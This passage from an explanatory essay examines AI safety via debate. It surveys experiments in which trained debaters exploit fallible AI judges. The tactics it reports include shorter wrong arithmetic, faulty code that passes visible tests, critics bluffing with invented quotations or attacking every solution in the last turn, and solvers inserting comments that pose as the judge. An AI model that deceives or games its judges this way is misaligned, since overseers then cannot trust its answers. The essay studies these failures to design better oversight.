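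In the same experiment, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, although another AI model that compared single arguments out of context rated the arguments against the debaters' beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A lasting advantage for sincere debaters would partly offset a liar's freedom to choose a plausible falsehood, but Carro and colleagues leave open whether the advantage will last in more capable systems.

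The actual judge in these debates was another AI model, instructed to be objective, and it did not play the part the debaters had been told about. It still picked the same side of a question in about 85% of the debates about it, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. Some positions may also be easier to defend.

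### What training against a fallible judge produces

A debater can end up with a plausible falsehood without planning to lie. During training, a model produces many answers and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts some wrong answers, the model will learn to give those too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect this to happen with AI systems that do safety research, even if the systems have no wish to deceive. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

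*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by Chenyu Zhou, measured this with school mathematics problems. A small model answered the problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. Zhou had the model answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, so that it would make some mistakes.

After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%. Only about 20% of the answers were right, the same as before. The wrong answers that fooled the judge were neatly set out and shorter on average than before training, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge did not become more lenient, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused the problem.

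The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, so a judge can only slightly overrate a model that is nearly always right. This limits what one can conclude from Zhou's only test on factual questions, in which training did not make the judge overrate the answers. The model was already right on 89% of the questions, so the gap could have been at most 11 percentage points.

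Zhou also produced the effect without training, by giving the judge more answers to choose from. A model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou selected a program that the judge accepted. With one program to choose from, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the share of selected programs that worked. With 16, it was 59 points higher. As in the liar's arithmetic, the larger choice made the selected program more convincing, but the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

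Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a similar search on four coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote twelve rounds of eight programs, and the best two in each round served as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge overlapping ranges of numbers. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs got a high score and passed every test available to the search, but failed a set of hidden tests.

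These programs were good lies because they contradicted nothing the scoring checked and matched a mistake the judge tended to make. The judge described what the faulty line did and gave that as a reason for full marks. When Gozel asked the judge to do the task itself, it succeeded in one attempt out of three.

Zhou found that judges resist plausible false answers much better if they write down their own answer first. Gozel tried this on a second task, where the judge's own answer was wrong. In one of two runs, the programs scored exactly as badly on the hidden tests as the judge's answer did. Training a model with a judge that has to rely on its own answer can therefore lead the model to repeat the judge's mistakes.

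### Whether a better judge slows this down

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the damage depends on how far the debater outclasses the judge or simply on how good the judge is. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics against several AI judges, making twelve pairings. In eleven of them, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged.

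No pairing improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points, but the judge accepted more answers in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. By the end, most judges accepted between 76% and 99% of wrong answers, and the best judge accepted about half. In a typical example, the answer adds up the pictures that three people drew, and every step is right until the last, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

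Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end (correlation −0.69, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang also chose two comparisons in advance to test how quickly judges were fooled. In the main one, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the other judge. It was also slightly worse in absolute terms, which fits the simpler explanation that less accurate judges are easier to fool. But with only twelve pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations.

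If the judge's own ability matters most, debate is poorly suited to claims the judge cannot check. A judge can get better at assessing arithmetic claims by learning more arithmetic, but the committee cannot work out what a sealed report contains, however able its members are.

### Adding an opponent

Unlike the models that Zhou, Gozel and Wang studied, those that Wells and colleagues trained had an opponent to point out their mistakes. A proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a judge decides whether to accept it. In a longer version, the proposer replies and the critic responds once more before the judge decides. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, and the judge had 8 billion parameters.

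The proposer's solutions improved during training. They were better than those of a model trained to persuade the same judge with no critic, but worse than those of a model trained directly on the right answers. However, in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge began to reject correct solutions.

The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained an error. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a judge as large as the debaters. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic for every rejection and give it the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that its objection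 is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

Wells and colleagues suggest that solutions improved even as verdicts got worse because the proposer still had a reason to give the best solution it could, even though the judge would probably reject it. They did only one training run of each kind, so they treat the results as early signs that the methods can work, not as a comparison between them.

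Other experiments also found that an opponent helps. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a LessWrong post, describes choosing the best of up to 20 proposed solutions to ten coding questions. Choosing solutions only by the judge's preference made them win more often but be right less often, and adding a round of criticism removed this effect. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate, but training single advisers to persuade did not.

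In all these experiments, the judge could look again at the part of the solution, program or quoted text that the opponent pointed out. An opponent may therefore not help in the same way when a debater invents findings from a report the judge cannot read.

### Invented facts and other ways to fool a judge

The studies in this area cover several different kinds of deception, and most of them could be caught by a careful enough judge.

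| Study | What fooled or might fool the judge | How a careful judge could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| *More Convincing, Not More Correct* | Wrong arithmetic and faulty code | Solve the problem or run the code |
| Wang | Wrong arithmetic | Redo the sum |
| Gozel | Faulty code | Run more tests |
| Wells and colleagues | Harsh, unfounded criticism | Work through the solution |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, training without a critic | Comments posing as the judge's or the critic's, and an authoritative tone | Ignore them and check the mathematics |
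| Liu and colleagues | Length, jargon, fallacies and anchoring | Consider only the evidence and the logic |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | False statements about real developments | Look the facts up |

Only the last of these is close to the hospital committee's situation, since the judges were non-experts deciding questions of fact, and even there the debaters did not choose what to lie about. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe how debate does on average, not against the worst claim a debater could find. They cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, which argues that the worst case is what matters.

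None of these studies isolates the effect of inventing an uncheckable fact to suit the judge. To measure it, an experimenter could ask the judge to rate the plausibility of various claims about a record that only the debaters will see. Some dishonest debaters would then be given a false claim at random, while others would choose one after seeing the judge's ratings. The difference between the two groups' win rates would show how much choosing the claim helps. Repeating the experiment with 4 and then 20 claims to choose from would test whether having more options helps as much as the arithmetic predicts.

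## Giving the judge something to check

The debater who lies about broken hips gets away with it because the hospital committee can't read the trial report. Suppose the drug regulator has a copy and agrees to show the committee one page, which either debater may choose. The opponent could ask for the page that lists injuries and expose the lie. A liar who expects this is better off not mentioning hips, so the committee may never need to look at a page.

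### One pixel each

Irving and colleagues built the image game that accompanied their proposal around this idea. The hidden picture is a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters can talk and draw rectangles to show which part of the picture they mean. Each may reveal the true colour of only one pixel during the debate.

In their example, Alice honestly says that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, can't admit that there is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing outside and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to answer this, and they go on until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible reply left. Alice then reveals the pixel and wins.

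If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel and Bob knows it, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The judge can therefore accept a long series of claims without checking any of them. Irving and colleagues conclude that the one-pixel limit is not serious, and that the game is limited instead by the length of the debate and whether the judge can follow it. They played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how it worked, but they left formal experiments for later.

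The same rule would fix the debate about the 1,024 patient files. When the files recorded 50 strokes and Alice claimed 31, Bob could lead the debate to a file she had left out, but the committee still sided with her because it considered 31 more likely. If somebody can open that file, the committee sees the stroke and Alice loses. If her total is right, Bob can't find a file that contradicts it. The committee's opinion about the total no longer affects the result.

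This works only if the opponent knows the truth and the claim identifies something the judge can check. Revealing a pixel can't refute a remark that the animal looks friendly. Exposing one lie also has to decide the debate. If the judge only ignored the exposed claim, Alice could tell ten lies, have one exposed and still benefit from the other nine. Irving and colleagues therefore want one flawed argument to be enough to lose, unlike in competitive debating, where speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. They worry that judges will find this rule unnatural. A judge persuaded by one of Bob's points may still believe it after Alice has shown that another was misleading.

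The order of moves matters too. If Bob uses his pixel to check a claim that turns out to be true, Alice can lie safely from then on. If she saves a lie for the last turn, he can't expose it. The judge can prevent both by ending the debate as soon as someone reveals a pixel, and by ignoring new claims in the final turn.

### When rivals can prove what they say

Economists have studied a more general version, in which interested parties can hide facts but can't fake them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information.

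They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is well informed and thinks strategically. Suppose only the manufacturer addresses the hospital committee, and it can choose whether to show the report's page on strokes. If it withholds the page, a sceptical committee will assume that the results are bad for the drug, so the manufacturer will show the page whenever they are good. But the committee must know that the page exists and what the manufacturer wants. A committee that has never thought of strokes won't notice that the page is missing.

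Competition doesn't generally make up for a decision maker's lack of this knowledge or sophistication. But Milgrom and Roberts find that it reduces, and may remove, the need for prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision maker is trying to do what is best for the parties. For example, an opponent who wants the committee to reject the drug will give it the kind of warning it wanted from a debate by showing it the page on strokes, even if the committee had never thought of strokes.

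AI debaters meet the condition of opposed interests because one wins only if the other loses. Lipman and Seppi explain why opposition helps so much when speakers can prove only a little. Whenever the listener is about to draw a wrong conclusion, someone has an incentive to correct it.

Sometimes only one side needs to be able to prove its case. The debater defending the drug would find it hard to prove that a long report never mentions extra strokes, but the debater attacking the drug can prove that the report does mention them by showing one page. If the attacker never shows that page, the committee can infer that it doesn't exist.

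The inference is weaker if the attacker can't always get the page. Suppose 10% of reports contain the finding, and the attacker can show it in 80% of those cases. A committee that rejects drugs only on proof is then right 98% of the time, compared with 90% if it relies on its prior. When the attacker shows nothing, the chance that the report contains the finding falls from 10% to about 2%. The committee still accepts the drug in those remaining cases, where an honest attacker warned it about strokes but couldn't prove it.

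### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Experimenters have mostly replaced the pixels with quotations. In the study by Michael and colleagues, each human debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations from the story. On average, a debate revealed 3.5% of the story. Judges started with almost no idea of the answer, and they chose the right one in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous, so even someone who had read the whole story would probably have been right only about 92.5% of the time.

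Consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters combined, so the number of quotations doesn't explain the advantage of debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes anything to support it. An unused pixel works the same way. A consultancy has no opponent, so a claim can't gain credibility by going unrefuted, and judges have to get the evidence out of the consultant themselves. In 52% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, they failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

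When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

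AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used questions from the same collection and a later model, GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 possible arguments, and another copy picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched.

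| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half of the gap. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy. Pooling the verdicts of up to six people, with more weight on confident verdicts, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Voting could help here because the judges shared no mistaken prior and had each read a different debate about the same question.

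Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were, mainly by changing how many arguments they could choose from. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the extra choice helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent. More persuasive consultants had the opposite effect, because the extra choice helped those arguing for the wrong answer more. Choosing the most convincing argument therefore improved judges' accuracy only when an opponent could reply and the judge could trust the quotations.

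### Testing the quotation tool

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates and consultancies in which the speakers could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both speaker and judge. The judge was less accurate without quotations in both debates and consultancies, which Khan and colleagues attributed to lying being easier. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the debaters' own arguments helped the liar more than the honest side. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments, because a mixture is easier for people to read and closer to how people use these models.

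In a second test, Khan and colleagues checked whether the judge paid attention to the verification marks by altering them in debates on 150 questions, without changing the quoted words. In some versions they removed the marks from one debater's quotations, and in others they relabelled that debater's verified quotations as unverified. Under the original instructions, the judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, and its accuracy stayed about the same whichever debater's quotations they altered.

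They then explained the marks more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. With these instructions, relabelling the liar's quotations as unverified made the judge more accurate, and relabelling the honest debater's made it less accurate. This is how a judge who trusts only verified quotations should behave. But AI judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations even when told not to, so a judge may not use a check even if it is reliable.

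The marks may have affected the debaters too. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and weaker ones were more likely to make quotations up. Choosing arguments for their persuasiveness also raised the number of verified quotations for every model tested. This suggests that a debater trying to win will use genuine evidence when the judge rewards it. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

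Khan and colleagues say that without the tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the original would have no way to find out. The hospital committee is in that judge's position with the sealed report.

### When the judge can see everything

Debate has helped less when the judge could already see the evidence. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran two experiments with human debaters and judges who had access to the passage. Debate didn't help the judges answer the questions in either experiment (*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*). Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found smaller gains over consultancy when nothing was hidden from the judge.

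Khan and colleagues ran into similar trouble before they settled on hidden stories. They had GPT-4 debate itself and judge the debates on ten standard tests. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than the best method without debate. GPT-4 debaters also failed to improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2, which was apparently not good enough at weighing their arguments.

Much of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments may therefore have come from giving the judge evidence, and less from helping the judge reason. Debate would then help the hospital committee, whose main problem is missing evidence, but only if someone could quote the report.

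These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, and their failures with weak judges may be due more to those models than to debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026), tested debate with newer models. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and the judge could see each problem and solution in full. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which the solver argued for its solution without a critic.

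Elasky and colleagues scored judges on macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right solutions and how well they identify wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
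|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs and made no reliable difference to the other two. The first figure depends partly on the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points with simpler ones. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions or, for Opus 4.5, rejecting fewer right ones. Weak judges can therefore benefit from debate even when nothing is hidden from them, which the older experiments had left in doubt.

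In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. Because the same two pairs fell short on both the critic's ability and the judge's checking, we can't tell from this study which matters more. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

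Like the judge that ignored the verification marks in the earlier study, the judges that stopped checking could have tested a claim but took somebody's word for it. Better instructions or a better model may fix that, but they wouldn't help a committee with a sealed report, which has no way to check.

### What a true quotation leaves open

A verified quotation proves only that certain words are in a document. A debater can still mislead the judge by quoting selectively. Suppose the report states that 31 patients who took the drug had strokes, and the next sentence states that 32 patients who did not take it also had strokes. A debater who quotes only the first sentence can make it look as if the drug causes strokes.

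Selective quotation works better for consultants than for debaters, because consultants have no opponent to quote the passages they leave out. Khan and colleagues found that dishonest consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided those that would prove them wrong. When a judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, the judge couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

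But an opponent has to find the right passage. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% the right answer was hard to show by quoting. (A debate could have more than one problem.) Better debaters should choose poor quotations less often, but some answers may still be hard to show by quoting, for example when they depend on the tone of a whole story.

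It is especially hard for a debater to show the judge that something is absent. Irving and colleagues encountered this problem in a game with handwritten digits, white on black, in which AI debaters took turns revealing pixels to an AI judge and said nothing except which digit they were arguing for. The judge could name the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar chose the six pixels between them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

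The rules allowed the debaters to reveal only white pixels, however, and this probably explains most of the lies that worked. Liars found it easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. A black pixel where an 8 would be white would have refuted the 8, but the honest debater couldn't reveal one. Quotations have the same weakness, because they can't show what a document leaves out. The debater attacking the drug might say that the report never compares the two groups' strokes. If this is false, the defender can refute it with one quotation. But no single quotation can prove it if it is true, so the committee has to rely on the defender's failure to quote a comparison.

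The source may also be wrong. This could hardly happen in the experiments with stories, because whatever the author wrote about an invented world is true of that world. A trial report is only evidence about real patients. If the doctors failed to record strokes, an honest debater and a dishonest one can both quote the report accurately, and the committee will approve a dangerous drug. If the debaters then argue about how careful the doctors were, the committee again can't check the claim and must judge it by its prior.

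Many facts aren't in any document. Khan and colleagues point out that stronger models may have learned things in training that they can't easily cite. The researchers expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. These tools give the judge something to check if someone can run the simulation or repeat the measurement, but they don't help with what one person said to another in an unrecorded conversation.

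### Checking after the verdict

The committee may have to decide about the drug this month, while the report is still sealed. If a regulator later opens a sample of such reports, debaters who lied can be penalized even after winning.

Let W be the value of a win, g the amount by which a lie raises the chance of winning, q the chance that auditors check the claim, and F the penalty if they find that it was false. On average the lie gains gW and costs qF, so it doesn't pay if

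F > gW ÷ q

If a lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 50 percentage points and auditors check 5% of claims, the penalty for a caught lie has to exceed ten times the value of a win (0.5 ÷ 0.05) to deter lying.

A penalty of 0.5 works if the committee tosses a coin whenever the debaters contradict each other, because a debater who would certainly lose by admitting the truth can raise their chance of winning from 0 to 0.5 by denying it. If the committee follows its prior instead, denying a surprising truth can raise that chance from 0 to 1, so the penalty has to be twice as large.

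| Share of claims audited | Penalty needed if a lie adds 0.5 | Penalty needed if a lie adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than 50 wins | More than 100 wins |
| 5% | More than 10 wins | More than 20 wins |
| 20% | More than 2.5 wins | More than 5 wins |
| 50% | More than 1 win | More than 2 wins |

Suppose the committee tosses a coin when the debaters contradict each other, and the penalty is 12 wins. If the report contains no finding of extra strokes, an audit won't penalize a debater who denies there is one. If the report does contain one, the same denial loses the debater an average of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 wins and gains only 0.5. The debater now benefits from the denial only when it is true. The limit on the judge's accuracy depended on debaters having the same incentives whatever the report contains, so it no longer applies. The committee can learn from what the debaters say without opening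 this particular report.

A penalty too small to stop every lie can still help. If 5% of debates are audited and the penalty is 6 wins, the average penalty for a lie is 0.3 of a win. In the earlier example, a penalty of that size raised the committee's accuracy to almost 93%.

In Vaccari's model, bigger lies carry bigger penalties. No speaker tells a lie whose penalty outweighs the benefit of winning, so a listener who knows the penalties can rule some lies out. Raising the penalties for one speaker also makes the other reveal more, so auditing one debater more closely might make both more honest.

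Auditors make mistakes, which limits how large the penalty can be. If they are wrong about 10% of the claims they check, the penalty must exceed about 11 wins, instead of 10, to deter lies. But they will also penalize some honest debaters. If a true claim also raises the chance of winning by 0.5, a penalty above 100 wins would make it safer for an honest debater to keep quiet about a real danger.

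Rare audits also provide a weak training signal. If a debater lies 20 times, there is a 36% chance that auditors check none of those lies, in which case training will have favored lying. Training would need many audited debates before the rare large penalties outweighed the frequent small gains.

Lies that depend on other lies are easier to deter. If a debater needs ten false claims to win and auditors have a 5% chance of checking each one, they have a 40% chance of checking at least one, so a penalty of about 1.25 wins is enough to deter the debater. A debater who can win with a single plausible falsehood is the hardest to deter.

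The opponent can make audits much more efficient by telling the auditors which claim to check. This applies the one-pixel rule after the verdict. Suppose a debate contains 100 claims, and one false claim decides it. Auditors who check five claims at random will find the lie 5% of the time. If they check only the claim the opponent names, they will find it every time with a fifth of the work, and a penalty of just over half a win will deter the lie.

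None of this works if no audit will ever be possible. The penalty needed grows without limit as q approaches zero, and at zero no penalty is large enough. If the manufacturer has destroyed the patient files, nobody can compare them with what a debater said about them. And nobody can observe whether a particular patient who had a stroke would have had one without the drug.

A dishonest debater can take advantage of this by lying only about things auditors can't check. If auditors will read the trial report, the debater can claim that a doctor on the trial privately admitted to seeing more falls than the report mentions, rather than invent a table of broken hips. Auditing 5% of all claims doesn't deter this lie, because it has no chance of being audited. The committee could refuse to count claims that nobody will ever be able to check, but it would then also ignore a doctor who really had seen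 more falls.

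## Judging rules that do not rely on checking the fact

Even if nobody will ever open the trial report, the hospital committee can change how it picks a winner. It could ignore claims that come without proof, let a debater win by showing that nobody can settle the question, question copies of each debater separately, or allow for its own mistakes. None of these rules shows the committee what the report says, so unless a rule makes lying harder than telling the truth or penalizes it more, it can only change which mistakes the committee makes.

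### Burden of proof

Courts often have to rule without knowing what happened, so they decide in advance which side has to prove a disputed fact, usually the side that asserts it. If that side fails, the court treats the fact as if it had never happened.

The committee could do the same by making debater A prove that the trial found extra strokes. A can't prove it, so A loses. In a hundred debates, this gives 90 right decisions, the same number as following the 10% prior. Making B prove that the drug is safe gives only ten. Both rules decide the winner before the debate starts, so the debaters' arguments don't affect the result.

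Putting the burden on B still does less harm overall if accepting a dangerous drug is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one. With a burden of proof, the committee has to state openly which error it considers worse.

When the burden is on A and the drug is dangerous, B wins by asking for proof that A can't give, without having to invent figures or keep a story consistent. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses Gaskins's complaint that public argument increasingly takes the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". A can also demand proof from B, since B's claim that "the trial found no extra strokes" is an assertion too. The committee can avoid a dispute over wording by attaching the burden to an outcome, such as rejecting the drug, instead of to whoever makes the assertion.

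In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studies where the burden of proof should fall when the parties can prove some things. An arbitrator decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Both sides can show genuine evidence, but the arbitrator doesn't know how much each has. A side that shows nothing may be hiding something or may have nothing to show, so the arbitrator can't just assume the worst. Shin found that the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule, based on a probability distribution over the possible facts and adjusted for how well informed each side is likely to be.

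In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, Demougin and Fluet (2007) find that this adjustment tends to put the burden on the better-informed side, because its silence is more suspicious. In one of their examples, the evidence both sides have is 1.7 times as likely if the defendant was careless as if the defendant was careful. Suppose the plaintiff can get the remaining evidence 80% of the time and the defendant 60% of the time, and neither shows any. The plaintiff would probably have shown helpful evidence, so the ratio drops to 0.95 and the defendant wins. If the percentages are swapped, the ratio rises to 3.1 and the plaintiff wins.

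The same reasoning would help the committee if the debaters could sometimes show it the page on strokes. Suppose B could show the page 95% of the time when it is favourable, and A could show it 20% of the time when it is unfavourable. If neither shows it, the odds that the trial found extra strokes rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%, and the committee should reject the drug. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) prefers hearing two opposed parties to relying on an arbitrator's own investigation, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because hearing both parties lets the arbitrator assign the burden of proof well, as in this example.

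*Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) examines a blunter method, in which the judge refuses to hear one side, so the other side's silence counts against it. The paper finds that this can help when presenting evidence is costly, but not when it is free.

All these models assume that the parties can hide evidence but can't forge it. Both of the committee's debaters have read the whole report, but neither can show any of it. Demougin and Fluet find that when both sides have equal access to the evidence, their incentives to hide it cancel out and no adjustment is needed. The committee therefore has only its prior to go on.

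### A burden of proof in debate training

In their August 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues wrote a burden of proof into the judge's instructions. The judge could accept standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. But the judge had to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on a more advanced outside result, such as a theorem or a claim from a paper or blog post, without proving it in full. The instructions warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist.

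The solver and the critic were copies of a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school contest. The critic could write at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic got the rest. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model either with the same judge but no critic or directly on the known answers.

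Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver kept its peak accuracy. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The two-point gain is small and comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. Keeping the peak accuracy is more useful, because people who train a model on questions without known answers can't see when its accuracy has peaked.

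The study doesn't show how much the burden-of-proof instruction contributed, since the judge had it both with and without a critic. The instruction evidently wasn't enough by itself, because the judge without a critic still came to accept unjustified claims.

The rule does fairly little harm in mathematics. A correct solution loses if it cites a genuine but advanced theorem, but the solver can often prove the theorem or find another route. In contrast, reasoning cannot prove what a trial found. The judge also decides which facts are standard enough to need no proof, so its prior can still lead it to accept a false statement that sounds like textbook knowledge or reject a true but obscure one.

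The instruction also applied only to the solver's claims. Kenton and colleagues ran a version with a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. This easily swayed the judge, even though it could read the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to the normal judge's level. A reply can expose a false quotation by sending the judge back to the text, but it would only add another denial in a dispute about a sealed report, which the judge cannot read.

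Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. In most runs, the critic's instructions were to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. By the end of training, it attacked solutions just as a critic instructed to make the strongest case against them did.

### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues expected that debate would be unable to settle some questions, and they wanted to avoid misleading answers to them. They proposed that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The debater has to make this argument because one who could win just by saying that nobody knows would say so about every question.

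In their holiday example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. They also describe a debate about who wins a long game, in which only a hundred moves can be played. Alice says that a hundred moves won't settle the question and tries to prolong the game, while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within a hundred moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question; otherwise, Alice was right.

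The hospital committee could easily check an argument for ignorance. It knows that it can't read the report and that the debaters disagree only about what the report contains. A debater who points this out is right whether or not the trial found extra strokes. The opponent can win only by producing something the committee can check, such as a printed warning.

A dishonest debater would use the rule to avoid losing. Suppose a public register shows the drug is dangerous, so B would normally lose. B can say that a confidential appendix corrects the register and nobody can settle the matter without it. Barnes and colleagues worried about a similar tactic, in which a debater forces a draw with an argument so long or confusing that the opponent can't find the flaw. Irving and colleagues write that people would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. People might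 not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent couldn't win by pointing that out.

Abstaining can also prevent many right decisions. A will allege extra strokes in every debate, because saying nothing would mean losing. A committee that abstains whenever a debate depends on a sealed report will therefore abstain in all hundred debates, giving up ninety right decisions to avoid ten wrong ones. If all wrong decisions are equally bad, this is worthwhile only if an abstention is less than a tenth as bad as a wrong decision.

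If accepting a dangerous drug is 20 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, abstaining becomes more attractive. Accepting every drug then does as much harm as 200 needless rejections, and rejecting every drug causes 90. Abstaining on every drug is better than both if each abstention does less than 0.9 times as much harm as a needless rejection. But if patients go without the drug while the committee waits, an abstention has the same effect as a rejection during that time. The main advantage of abstaining is that the committee knows it has no answer and can try to get the report.

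In training, a judge that abstains still has to give the debaters some reward. If each gets half a win, the debater whom the prior disfavours will always plead ignorance and get 0.5 instead of 0. Training then stops teaching debaters to tell plausible falsehoods, but it doesn't teach them to tell the truth either. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary experiments, debate did no better than training without a critic. The problems in those experiments all had answers, so the result is weak evidence about questions that nobody can settle.

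### Questioning copies of a debater

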